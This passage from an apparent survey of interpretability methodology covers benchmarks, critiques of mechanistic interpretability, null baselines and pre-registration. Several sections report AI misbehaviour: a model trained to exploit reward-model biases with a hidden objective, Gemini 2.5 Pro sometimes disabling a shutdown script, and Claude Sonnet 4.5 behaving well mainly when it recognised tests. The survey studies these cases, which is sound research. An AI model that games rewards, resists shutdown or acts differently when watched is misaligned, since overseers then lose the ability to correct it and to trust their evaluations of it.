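| Trained directions (distributed alignment search) | 95% | 77% | 75% |
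| Selected plain numbers | 84% | 63% | 66% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 73% | 51% | 64% |
| The whole activation | 61% | 44% | 48% |

Distributed alignment search scored highest, as expected, because its training directly maximizes this score. The middle two rows are a fairer comparison, since the same procedure learned which numbers or features to select. Averaged over layers, autoencoder features scored lower than plain numbers on all 16 combinations of model and variable tested with both, though sometimes by only a point. This agrees with *AxBench*, but both benchmarks test concepts chosen in advance. SAEBench could not have shown the gap because it compares autoencoders only with each other.

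No method found the carry variable convincingly. Gemma's results were at chance, and the best average for Llama was 54%. Either the methods missed the variable, or the models add without using one.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported a competition on the same benchmark, in which no method won on both performance ratio and distance. One team averaged the scores of four circuit-finding methods and raised the performance ratio for GPT-2 on indirect objects to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team used the bootstrap to discard connections whose effects changed sign between samples of prompts. Its method had some of the smallest distances, but for Llama on multiple-choice questions its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients over inputs.

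To find causal variables, one team added non-linear transformations to distributed alignment search. Average accuracy on the variable for a city's country in Llama rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warned that flexible transformations can find variables that the model doesn't contain, as Hewitt and Liang had found with powerful probes. The gain therefore needs checking against a null baseline.

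### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a behavior closer to what safety researchers worry about. They trained a model to exploit some of the biases in reward models, and it also exploited others that were only described in its training text. Anthropic later tried natural language autoencoders on this model.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed to find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and wrote prompts designed to expose the behaviour.

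The game showed that people could uncover a hidden objective, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the same teams had both the weights and the data. Only one of the four teams failed, and even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with less access. In Anthropic's later tests, AI agents did well just by searching the pretraining data, which suggests that the data mattered a great deal.

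### Whether the results carry over

Models built with known answers may be unlike natural ones, whose answers nobody fully knows. Lindner and colleagues replied that researchers should treat success on compiled models as a minimum bar, since a method might exploit their tidy layout. Gupta and colleagues went further and called their benchmark a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find accurate circuits in such small models won't give faithful results on the most capable ones.

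That argument works only if the small models are easier in every way that matters to the method. Their tiny gradients are a counterexample, and Lindner and colleagues accept that some methods may depend on features that only natural models have. In the circuit results above, patching every connection did worse than chance on the built model but best on GPT-2. The method was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain the poor result on the built model. Its score on GPT-2 doesn't prove that it found the right circuit there, because a faithful circuit can still be incomplete.

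Planted faults have a similar weakness. Casper and colleagues point out that networks usually learn planted triggers as very strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. They also doubt that failure on 12 triggers is strong evidence against a tool.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure completeness without a known circuit, so they included one built model. For the track on variables, they mostly chose algorithms supported by earlier research, but accept that the models may not contain them in that form. Built and natural models are more useful together. For example, if a method finds the carry variable in a network trained to carry but not in Llama, that would be some evidence that Llama adds in another way. If the method fails on both, its failure on Llama is only weak evidence about how Llama adds.

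## The dispute over whether mechanistic interpretability repeated earlier mistakes

Researchers found in 2018 that some saliency maps looked almost the same for trained and random networks, and in 2025 that the scores for sparse autoencoder features were also almost the same for both. Because Olah had chosen the name "mechanistic interpretability" partly to escape the bad reputation of saliency maps, critics asked whether the new field had repeated the mistakes of saliency research.

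### Casper's charge

Stephen Casper of MIT, who led the benchmark of planted triggers, made the case at length in a 2023 series of online essays, the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He thought an explanation should help someone predict what a network will do, change the network, or replace it with something simpler. If the image generated for a neuron looks like a dog, "this neuron detects dogs" is still a hypothesis, even after photographs of dogs activate the neuron. Casper wanted researchers to remove the neuron and learn something useful from the result.

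He thought many well-known papers relied too much on chosen examples. The cover image of a 2017 article on feature visualization by Olah and others was easy to describe, but typical images from a deep layer of another network, Inception-v4, were much murkier. *Zoom In* presented a few circuits without correcting for how many others the team could have picked. Casper had the same worry about tasks, because the papers didn't explain how they had chosen them. Suppose researchers try 20 behaviours, and each has a 10% chance of producing a neat but misleading circuit. The chance of finding at least one is

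1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

so a reader needs to know about the other 19.

Casper also objected to proxy measures. To test whether a new activation function made neurons more interpretable, researchers at Anthropic measured in 2022 how easily people could form a hypothesis about each neuron. This measure counts a guess as a success before anyone has tested it. Casper admitted that he had relied on proxies in some of his earlier work.

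His most serious technical objection was that a search for circuits may create a mechanism that the full network never used. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues got networks with random weights to perform tasks just by deleting the connections that hurt performance. A circuit search also deletes connections and keeps a part that can do the task. This is a good reason to distrust a circuit when the only evidence for it is that it works alone. The objection matters less when researchers also remove the circuit from the intact model, or check it against the weights.

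Despite these criticisms, Casper praised the ablation tests in the indirect-object study and thought the work on curve detectors and modular addition left little room for plausible doubt. But people could easily guess the mechanisms in such simple tasks, and he doubted the same approach would work for the complicated failures that matter for safety. In an interview on the AXRP podcast (2023), he said he wanted a mix of basic science and engineering but thought basic science was getting too large a share.

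AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* makes the broader charge that none of the field's findings have lasted. That is too strong, because the claim that the curve detectors respond to curves has held up fairly well, and researchers still use activation patching, though they now know more about how it can mislead.

### Old ideas under new names

Casper also accused AI safety researchers of rediscovering known work. He had co-written a survey of more than 300 papers on the internals of neural networks. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and the safety community had contributed a significant part of the work in only four of them. He had often heard people in that community advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

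Superposition was Casper's main example. Other researchers had studied mixed representations since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement". In 2016, Arora and colleagues had used "superposition" to describe how the numbers representing a word can combine its meanings. According to Casper, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions dates back to 1989.

Olah and colleagues did mention this research in *Zoom In*. They wrote that it studied essentially the same problem as resolving polysemantic neurons, but mostly dealt with known features in generative models. Casper accepted that they knew of the research but objected that they cited none of it. He thought the two groups had worked on the same problem without learning from each other because they used different vocabularies.

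His other examples vary in strength. Contrast-consistent search (2022) is a probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations, in this case for paired true and false statements. Casper was right that its inventors should have discussed earlier research on probes. The activation function that Anthropic tested makes neurons in a layer compete, an idea already used in a well-known image classifier from 2012. He also argued that explaining a circuit amounts to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which researchers already knew to be very hard. That may be a good reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't show that one field reinvented the other.

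### Two communities studying language models

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how mechanistic interpretability developed separately from earlier work in natural language processing (NLP). NLP researchers had studied how language models work internally since about 2016. They started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and their field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. Mechanistic interpretability began with image classifiers and moved to language models in 2021. Many of its newcomers came from outside NLP, drawn by concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed publishing at all because it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed.

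The word "mechanistic" came to have four meanings, so the same work can count as mechanistic under one meaning but not another. The table applies them to saliency maps and to an early use of activation patching, which Geiger, Richardson and Potts presented at BlackboxNLP in 2020.

| Meaning | What counts | Patching in 2020 | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No |
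| Broad technical | Any research describing a network's internals | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the newer community | No | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research | Yes | Yes |

It became unclear which methods counted as mechanistic. Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide included activation patching but not ROME, a fact-editing method that relied on it. The distinction between mechanistic methods and saliency maps has also become less clear, because researchers now estimate the effects of patches with gradients, which many saliency maps also use.

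The evidence that the newer community ignored the older one is mostly anecdotal. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the language model readings in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability start with work from 2021 or 2022. They also quote complaints from language researchers, such as Jacob Andreas's joke about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Their only citation count covers ICML, a leading machine learning conference, where over three times as many papers in 2020 cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. This shows that machine learning researchers in general paid little attention to work on language, but it isn't specific to mechanistic interpretability. Counting how often papers from each community cited the other would be a better test. Saphra and Wiegreffe also sorted papers by their lead authors' backgrounds and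 connections, which makes the communities look separate even where they used the same methods.

### Whether researchers knew the earlier work

Olah knew about the problems with saliency maps. In March 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues) warned that many current methods for attributing an output to parts of the input seemed unreliable. It cites the constant-shift test by Kindermans and colleagues. One of the article's reviewers, Qiqi Yan, had helped develop integrated gradients, and its editor, Justin Gilmer, co-wrote the paper on weight randomization tests with Adebayo and colleagues seven months later.

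Olah also worked close to the people who ran the randomization tests. Five of the six researchers on the paper on those tests gave Google addresses, and Olah worked at Google Brain before moving to OpenAI. In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah recalled a senior colleague there so put off by saliency maps that he dismissed all interpretability as "bullshit". Olah was recalling this years later, but the 2018 article is evidence from the time.

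*Zoom In* (2020) cites none of the tests in its 44 references, although it quotes Ian Goodfellow, who helped develop the randomization tests, as saying that interpretability didn't even have the right definitions. It does cite other sceptical research, including a paper on single neurons by Ari Morcos, who called for falsifiable interpretability research later in 2020.

Several people worked on both sides of the supposed divide. Kim, who had helped invent *SmoothGrad* and test similar methods, used a picture from *SmoothGrad* to introduce saliency maps in a keynote (Kim, 2021). Martin Wattenberg co-wrote *SmoothGrad* and later the study of illusions in BERT's neurons. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, worked on both the 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2 and the later causal tracing paper. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the published version of the paper on illusions in patching and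 the reply that disputed it.

So the charge of ignorance is weak against the field's founders and researchers who moved between the communities, but more plausible against newcomers who learned from the guides.

### Whether the earlier tests applied

Some objections to saliency maps apply much less to explanations of weights. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* discussed one of them, path dependence, in which the credit each input gets depends on the order in which the inputs change. For example, if both inputs to f = x₁x₂ go from 0 to 1 and x₁ rises first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ rises first, x₁ gets it. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Neighbouring layers are connected almost entirely by weighted sums, so the article argued that attribution between them was well founded. Attribution from the output back to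 the pixels passes through many layers, each of which can reintroduce the problem. For layers further apart, the article offered weaker evidence, the team's experience that attribution between high-level features at the output was much more consistent than attribution to the input.

Olah and Jermyn say more generally, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, that a researcher can trust a striking pattern if it is too complex to be noise and cannot have come from the measuring method or any other source. They call this the signal of structure. The weights between the curve detectors meet this condition because they form clear curves and no photograph is involved. Some saliency maps don't, because their structure may come from the photograph. Olah and Jermyn applied the main lesson of the randomization tests and used it to explain why the evidence for circuits was better.

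By the same rule, features from sparse autoencoders need more care. An autoencoder learns from the activations a model produces as it processes text, which has its own structure. An impressive-looking feature for one word may therefore come entirely from the input, as the features of random transformers showed. Finding structure also shows only that there is something to explain, not what the explanation is. Nobody doubts that some neurons respond to both cats and cars, for example, but Cammarata has changed his mind about why they do.

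The lessons from probes carried over more directly. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that an autoencoder works like a probe trained without labels, so researchers still have to ask whether the model uses what the autoencoder detects. Studying a model's internals instead of its inputs did not avoid that question, because researchers already used probes on internals.

### Whether researchers followed the lessons

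Some groups used strong controls from the start. The 2020 study of gender bias compared GPT-2 with a network with random weights. The *Distill* team changed its methods after outside criticism. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about tuning curves and the importance of studying families of neurons, which they say made the work much stronger. Tests of how the curve detectors respond to rotated images became one of the paper's seven arguments.

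Sparse autoencoders are a more awkward case. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter defended the field by pointing out that researchers had trained autoencoders on random weights since Anthropic's first paper in 2023. The commenter had also found a feature that tracked a token's position, and said that a random transformer would not produce one. But in that first paper, features from the model with shuffled weights had already received higher automatic scores than features from the trained model. Researchers had run the right control, but they gave its result too little weight and went on using scores of this kind.

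In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) checked a later Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders against ten predictions he had made on 5 May 2024, before the paper came out. He admired the experiments but judged that the paper fell short of his expectations. Writing the predictions down first made it harder for him to change his standards after seeing the results, although they were still one critic's view of what the paper should achieve.

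Olah and Jermyn defend looser standards for a young field. They argue that tests that give a single number work well when researchers already know the plausible hypotheses, but in a new field the right hypothesis may not have occurred to anyone. A physicist in the 1800s comparing explanations of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics. A precise measurement is also of little use if it measures the wrong thing. In Anthropic's own work on autoencoders, one training technique looked promising based on summary statistics until people inspected the features and found the statistics misleading.

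This is a good argument for looking at features as well as scores. It does not justify leaving out a null baseline, because researchers can run one without a settled theory. Olah and Jermyn themselves warn that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics that neural networks were themselves once mocked, so he is wary of dismissing any area outright. This is a reason for patience but not evidence that the field will succeed, because people forget unfashionable ideas that failed more readily than those that worked. Potts wants interpretability to stay creative and chaotic. In notes to his comic rap song *Methodological disaster zone*, about a feud between supporters of sparse autoencoders and of causal methods, he suggests that the field worries too much about its methods. Yet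 he also asks for deeper theory, fewer toy problems and more practical successes, which is close to what Casper had asked for.

By the mid-2020s the communities had begun to mix. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) cites Doshi-Velez and Kim and Jacovi and Goldberg alongside the newer work on circuits. Casper and Wattenberg wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. Not knowing about the older criticisms is therefore now a much weaker excuse for omitting the controls that earlier critics called for.

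## 2024 to 2026: null baselines, stated assumptions and pre-registration

By 2024 researchers had invented most of the controls that critics asked for, but each team still decided which ones to run and how to report them. Several groups then proposed rules that every paper should follow, each meant to prevent a particular mistake, such as reporting a pattern that a random network would also produce or choosing the test after seeing the result.

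### False positives and null baselines

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis, they found points in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to track the photographs. They had tested thousands of points separately without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 points and a 1% chance of a false alarm at each, about 100 will look active even when there is no brain activity.

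*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for directions in its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Across many tests, some correlations were "significant", and a simple probe also did better than guessing. The researchers deliberately left out the usual correction for multiple tests, and they did not expect the correlations to remain significant with it.

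That correction can't remove a harder kind of false positive, in which a probe reads information about the words that even a random network passes on. The proposed test applies the whole method to B random versions of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

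The researchers tried this with 100 random versions of BERT. Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but did not significantly beat the random networks at any layer. Part-of-speech probes significantly beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since the words themselves provide much of it.

In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model. The model's token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. Part of this advantage may be due only to the random layers losing information, so the embeddings are a useful second baseline.

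*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as "fragility":

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample of prompts gives a different circuit | Report the uncertainty and correct for the number of tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Report how much error it leaves |
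| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits fit equally well | Report both, or find an experiment that separates them |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe reads a property, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it | Run a null baseline and narrow the claim |

Researchers would first state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. They would then report the remaining error, the uncertainty, the null baselines and any rival explanations that the evidence leaves open. Much of this takes little compute, because shuffling labels or rotating the activations at one layer requires no retraining. Researchers could still pick a measure that favours their explanation, but readers could see that they had done so.

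Papers usually report interchange intervention accuracy as a single number, though uncertainty is one of the easier items to add. If 90 of 100 swaps have the predicted effect, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, so a rival method's score of 93% is weak evidence that it is better. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides a method for calculating this uncertainty that remains valid even if researchers check the results as they come in. Tests on GPT-2's indirect-object circuit and on small image networks showed that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods.

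### Unstated assumptions

A researcher must assume three things to conclude from a successful patching experiment that a circuit is what produces a behaviour: the circuit includes every route to that behaviour, the patch did not open a dormant route, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims before someone else finds that those assumptions are false. They take the idea from econometrics, where authors normally state such assumptions at the start. This lets economists who disagree about causes argue about specific assumptions.

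Lin and Liu first audited ten papers. They chose the papers by hand, and one person coded them. None had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without further argument, and three did so in part. The other two were about how such methods fail.

The audit is harsh on the indirect-object study. It codes the study as having no test that could have proved its claim false, yet Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. Lin and Liu also fault them for not addressing the concern about dormant routes, which Makelov and colleagues did not raise until a year later.

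Two people then independently coded 30 papers using only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. They recorded no sections on assumptions, but this is weak evidence that the papers lacked them, because an abstract would rarely mention one. The coders found that 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an argument about causes, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between them. They agreed on how fully the authors had disclosed their assumptions for only 57% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu accept that the audits do not measure how common the problem is.

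Their rule has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the core assumptions fail.

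Authors may paste in standard wording to satisfy the rule. Lin and Liu recognise this risk and want reviewers to look for substance, though they also supply templates for authors to copy. Authors could avoid the rule entirely by describing their results without causal language, which would be an improvement if the evidence supports only a description.

### Claims stronger than their evidence

Joshi and colleagues focus on wording. They use three levels of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

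| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at one layer predict whether the model will refuse | Refusal is readable from this layer |
| Intervention | Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused a refusal in this case |

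Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher level, and even a successful intervention may fail against new ways of tricking the model.

Counterfactual questions are somewhat easier to answer for networks than for patients, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. Joshi and colleagues caution that the researcher must still specify what else to hold fixed.

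In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for each. For roughly half, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. The reading often depends on verbs such as "encodes", which they treat as potentially a strong causal claim, although some researchers may mean only that a probe can read the property. They attribute the gap to unsettled terminology and do not conclude that half the findings are unreliable.

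### Public review and running the code

Careful wording doesn't help readers who never hear that a result failed to replicate. Lan and colleagues point out that corrections and negative results are scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers are unlikely to find them. They propose a public platform where researchers could keep reviewing a paper after publication and post results too small for a separate paper.

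The platform would link each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on. If someone disproved an assumption, the platform would flag every claim that relied on it. Users would also debate guidelines for good experiments, supporting each with evidence and revising it when the evidence changed. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist may give a false sense of rigour, so they want the guidelines to be minimal and to form only one part of an evaluation.

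Public discussion can also miss errors that appear only when someone runs the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that run a study's code, try to reproduce its results, and test whether its findings extend to new models or data. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten written by people and 20 produced by AI agents. Half of the AI-produced pieces were replications of known work, and half were answers to open questions.

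Human judges found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. In one replication, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, but rerunning the experiment gave 0.72. The agent had used only a subset of the examples. The evaluating agents' agreement with the human judges was above 80% when they could run the code, and averaged about 45% when they could not.

The judges were three of the researchers, and only one of them examined each piece of research. MechEvalAgent also counted a check as failed if any of its three runs failed it, which tends to increase the number of extra problems. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but this is not an estimate for published papers, since AI agents had produced most of the sample and many failures involved missing packages or similar errors. A successful run shows only that the code produces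 the reported numbers, and the code could still measure the wrong thing.

### Fixing the test in advance

Casper had pointed out that readers of a circuit study need to know how many other behaviours the team tried. They also need to know how many analyses the team ran. With two output scores, three kinds of ablation and two sets of prompts, a researcher can analyse one circuit in 12 ways and report only the one that worked. Pre-registration means fixing the hypothesis, test and criterion for success in a dated record before collecting the data.

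Medicine adopted pre-registration because researchers often left disappointing trials unpublished or switched to reporting whichever outcome had improved. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. From 2005, a group of leading medical journals would not consider a new trial unless its investigators had registered it before enrolling patients. Psychologists took up the idea after many well-known findings failed to replicate. Some journals also introduced registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan and the journal agrees to publish the result whatever it is.

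Machine learning researchers tried a similar approach at NeurIPS conference workshops in 2020 and 2021, where reviewers judged proposals before the experiments were run. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) later applied the idea to research that builds predictive models. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) also uses clinical trials as its example. It argues that most interpretability research on DNA models uses one method and reports isolated successes, whereas clinical trials must also report adverse events.

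In 2026, Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate:

1. **Predict:** derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register the criterion before generating the test data, and test the prediction on new models.
2. **Intervene:** change the mechanism and measure the effect, with controls.
3. **Validate:** test whether the claim holds under different conditions without adjusting any settings.

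Bugaud tried pre-registration on small recurrent networks, looking for parts of the internal state that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the cases the registered test picked out were correct, and the test found 92.0% of the real cases. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds. A paper without pre-registration might have described only the two that passed. The failure rate depends on how promising the candidates were and how strict the thresholds, so it doesn't show that 13 of every 15 published claims are wrong.

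Much interpretability research can't start with a hypothesis. Nobody could have registered a test of curve detectors before someone noticed neurons that seemed to respond to curves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its rules for this reason. A researcher can explore first, then register a test on new data and label which results are exploratory and which come from the registered test. Two studies from November 2026 did this.

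### What two registered studies showed

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked whether language models compute intermediate results that they never write down. For example, a model might solve a + b − c by first computing a + b. Reading a + b from the activations with a probe doesn't show that the model computed it, because the probe may be combining copies of a and b.

Merin fixed the thresholds and possible verdicts for most tests before running them. An appendix lists the status and outcome of each analysis, including the following:

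| Test | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a + b is readable beyond copies of the inputs | Registered | Unclear: 0.118, below the threshold of 0.15 |
| The same question on new problems | Registered, with a threshold set after the first result | Word problems passed the new threshold of 0.025 but not the old one |
| Whether a method detects a value that the model is about to write | Registered | Failed, so Merin replaced the method |
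| Whether the replacement works on new cases | Registered | Passed in two models, but later gave a false positive in 1 of 270 artificial cases |

Without this record, a reader might see the successful second study and the method that worked but not know about the near miss or the failed method.

Merin also tested a published claim that models work out sub-answers only as they write them, using two-step arithmetic problems that the model Qwen2.5-7B answered directly. From one problem to another, Merin copied all the activations at five positions between the sub-answer's equation and the answer. If the model had been carrying the sub-answer forward, this should have produced a predictable new answer, but it did in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Copying the activations at one of the input numbers produced a predictable new answer in 88% to 90% of pairs, so the experiment could detect an effect.

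This null result supports the published claim for sub-answers carried forward on their own. In a follow-up that could also detect an answer formed early, the rate was about 8%. Merin's thresholds required at least 10% for a positive verdict and less than 2% for a negative one, so the verdict was "unclear". An author without thresholds could have presented 8% as either a discovery or a failure.

One registered rule turned out to be poor. It compared the effect of changing a + b with the effect of changing a − b, and the resulting verdict was that the model did not use a + b. Merin later found that this comparison was weak even in small networks that did use the value being tested. When compared with a random change instead, the effect of changing a + b was slightly above zero, which would have made the verdict "unclear".

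*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looked for information about a path that a model does not choose. Gemma 4 31B read descriptions of simple mazes and chose one of two branches. A probe had to identify a state on the other branch from the model's activations just before the choice, picking from six candidates in each of two related mazes. The registered criterion required the probe to beat four baselines on a sealed test set, which Sion opened once.

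The probe got both mazes right in 2.0% of 293 pairs, about the rate expected from guessing. A baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice got both right in 19.5%. The development data had already looked unpromising, but Sion kept to the plan and reported the failure.

Later exploratory work showed that the probe could not reliably identify even states named in the maze description, so its failure was not much evidence about the model. An improved probe got 69% of development pairs right. But only two states were possible at that point in the maze, one on each branch, and a method that identified the state on the chosen branch and named the other one got 82%. The improved probe could therefore have succeeded without reading anything about the rejected branch.

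Sion redesigned the mazes to prevent this, and corrected the chance level before collecting new data. The plan had set chance at 25% for getting both mazes in a pair right, but the right answer switched between the two mazes, so a probe with no information could get both right half the time by always giving opposite answers. Sion therefore scored each maze individually. The new probe passed its positive controls but identified the continuation of the rejected branch only 52.1% of the time, not significantly above the 50% expected by chance. Sion labelled this result exploratory and did not run a final test, which would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the development data.

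Sion's original plan was strict about baselines and thresholds, but it did not require first checking that the probe could detect something known to be present. A pre-registered positive control of this kind would have exposed the problem before Sion opened the test set.

### Dated files and external registries

Merin and Sion both kept their plans in their own repositories. Merin used commits, which are saved and dated versions of the files. Sion also recorded hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the file changes. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, defines "pre-registered" as a timestamped and hashed local file, and states that no third-party registry holds it.

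A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone calculated the hash, but not when that was, and authors can set the date of a commit themselves. Uploading the plan publicly before the experiment is better evidence of when it was written, because the hosting service keeps its own record. An external registry also shows which registered studies never led to a paper, whereas an author with ten private plans can publish the one that worked and never mention the others.

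Even an external registry gives weaker protection in interpretability than in medicine. A clinical trial takes months or years and involves many people, so it is hard to run one secretly before registering it. An interpretability researcher can run an experiment on a public model in an afternoon and then register the result as a prediction. Bugaud's procedure requires new test data to be generated after registration, which helps, but the researcher could still have tried similar data beforehand. Having someone else hold the test data would be safer, and some benchmarks already do this.

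Researchers may also have good reasons to change their plans. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, registered its main interventions and predictions. It added two experiments as dated amendments before running them, and labelled the controls added during revision as post hoc. One finding about newline characters held up only on the original dataset, so the paper limited its claim to that dataset.

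### Proposals and current practice

Most of these reforms are still proposals. Lin and Liu ask NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and similar conferences to add their rule to submission checklists. Bugaud has released a checklist and software. Lan and colleagues have not yet gathered users for their platform, and plan to test interest with surveys and workshops.

Leading machine learning conferences already ask authors about statistical significance and reproducibility, as Bai and colleagues note, and individual researchers now register interpretability experiments. These researchers chose their own rules and mostly kept their own records. Registration can hold them to those rules, but the field has not agreed on what the rules should be. In May 2026, the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* found no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable.

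## 2025 to 2026: practical use as a test of understanding

Pre-registration can stop researchers from changing a test after seeing the results, but it doesn't tell them which test to choose. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, argued for judging research by whether it helps with a real problem. Its eight authors include Neel Nanda, who had worked on the modular addition network, and Arthur Conmy, who had helped automate the search for circuits. Their team gave up its earlier goal of completely reverse-engineering networks.

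### A real goal and a measurable task

The team wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to go well. Because it can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet, it chooses a "North Star", a smaller goal on the way there, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. It then chooses a proxy task that it can measure on a current model. It starts with the simplest methods that might work, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and develops new ones only if those fail.

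A proxy task is worth using if success at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to their ultimate goal. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly chosen test but miss any model that lies without saying so.

The team drew this lesson partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of 2024 it measured progress mainly by reconstruction error, without knowing how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. It learned much more from practical tasks, on which simple methods often performed best.

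A proxy task can also test understanding directly. Two researchers supervised by the team suspected that training a model to reason mostly teaches it when to backtrack and reconsider, because the base model can already do so. They had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, consistent with their hypothesis.

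Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning and change its prompt, without examining the network's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

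### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition. They took the model's activations on a prompt suggesting a test and subtracted its activations on a prompt suggesting ordinary use. The difference is a steering vector, v, which they then subtracted from the model's activations h during the alignment tests:

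h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. Measured misalignment rose to about 8%. A single pair of prompts was enough to make the vector, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

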